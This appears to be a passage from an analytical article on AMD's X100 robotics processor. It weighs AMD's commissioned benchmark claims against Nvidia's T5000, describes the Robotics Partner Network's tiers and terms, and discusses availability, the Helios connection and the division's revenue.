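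AMD reports that the X100 was up to 3.4 times as reliable as the T5000, measured by missed control deadlines over ten missions, and had up to 1.6 times as much spare CPU capacity. A CPU advantage is believable, because ServeTheHome (2025) found that the Thor kit's CPU was about as fast as AMD's Ryzen AI 7 350, a laptop chip with half the X199's cores.

AMD commissioned the benchmark, though, and the tests didn't use an X100. They ran on a mini PC with the related Ryzen AI Max+ 395, set to the X199's speeds and a power limit of 120 watts. The mini PC approximates the X100's computing speed fairly well but its timing less well, because the X100 has different firmware. A battery-powered robot might also have to run the chip at much lower power. The benchmark also didn't test the FPGA, the part of AMD's platform with the most predictable timing, because the mini PC didn't have one.

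Jon Peddie Research's *AMD builds physical AI around balanced compute* treats the results as specific to this workload rather than as a general ranking, which seems right. The ratio of 3.4 means little without the number of missed deadlines, which AMD leaves out of its announcement. Missing 34 deadlines in a million instead of 10 would matter much less than missing 34 in a hundred instead of 10.

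AMD's claim that the X100 can run 2.3 times as many AI agents as the T5000 has even weaker support. It comes from another study AMD commissioned, in which the software company mimik modeled 455 workflows instead of running them on the two chips.

### What partners supply and what they agree to

AMD (2026) set up the Robotics Partner Network so that robot makers can find parts and software that already work with its chips. These companies and groups show the range of work involved. Some have joined the network, while others appear in AMD's list of partner announcements (2026) without a stated membership:

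| Company or group | What it contributes | Stated as a member |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch Rexroth | Systems integration, motion control | Yes |
| World Wide Technology, Makarena | Systems integration | Yes |
| MulticoreWare | Systems integration, robotics software | Yes |
| Nota AI | Software that compresses AI models | Yes |
| Digital Twin Consortium | Work on virtual copies of robots for training and testing | Yes |
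| Analog Devices | Sensing and control | No |
| congatec, IEI | Modules and boards with the X100 | No |
| Muks Robotics | Spaceo humanoid robots | No |

The integrators' membership comes from CRN, and Nota AI (2026) and the Digital Twin Consortium announced their own.

Joining the partner network is free but requires a nondisclosure agreement. AMD divides members into four tiers. Any qualified robotics company can enter the lowest, while the other three require a sponsor at AMD. Members move up by publishing products that pass AMD's tests on an agreed hardware configuration, which earns them more engineering help and joint marketing.

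The partner remains responsible for the finished product, including drivers, integration and safety certification, so a "Validated on AMD" label doesn't mean that a robot is safe to work beside people.

AMD's public terms include no minimum purchase and no duty to avoid Nvidia, so membership is weak evidence of future sales. A supply agreement is stronger evidence. The Next Web's *AMD teams up with Eric Trump-backed Foundation to build humanoid robots* (2026) reports that AMD will supply the computing hardware for the Phantom robots made by Foundation, a San Francisco startup.

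### Availability, and the connection to Helios

AMD (2026) began sending X100 samples to customers in June and expected production chips in the fourth quarter of 2026. It expected the Kria AI module, which other companies will build and sell, and general sales of the developer platform in the same quarter. By early December, AMD appears to have announced neither a price nor the start of general sales. No outside test of a finished Kria module seems to have appeared either.

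In principle, a company could train a robot's model on Helios and run it on an X100, which is why AMD includes its Instinct GPUs and Epyc processors in the partner network. ROCm runs on both Helios and the X100. But developers can also train a model on Nvidia's GPUs and move it to AMD's robot computer through common formats such as ONNX. Kernels tuned for the MI455X also won't necessarily run well on the X100, because its GPU has a different design.

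Many robot models are too small to need a rack. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Edge, for example, has 4 billion weights. Training it at a typical 16 bytes per weight would take 64 gigabytes of memory, plus working data, and a single MI455X has 432 gigabytes. Helios would be more useful for training much larger models or running many experiments at once. In its robotics announcements, AMD names no customer that uses Helios for either purpose.

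Robotics is also still too small to affect AMD's results much. AMD reports it within its embedded division, which had revenue of $1.109 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). That is 8% of AMD's total revenue and about an eighth of its data-center revenue. The division also sells chips for many other industries, and the X100 had not yet reached production. At an assumed price of $1,000 per processor, AMD would have to sell 7,000 to match the $7 million assumed earlier for one Helios rack.
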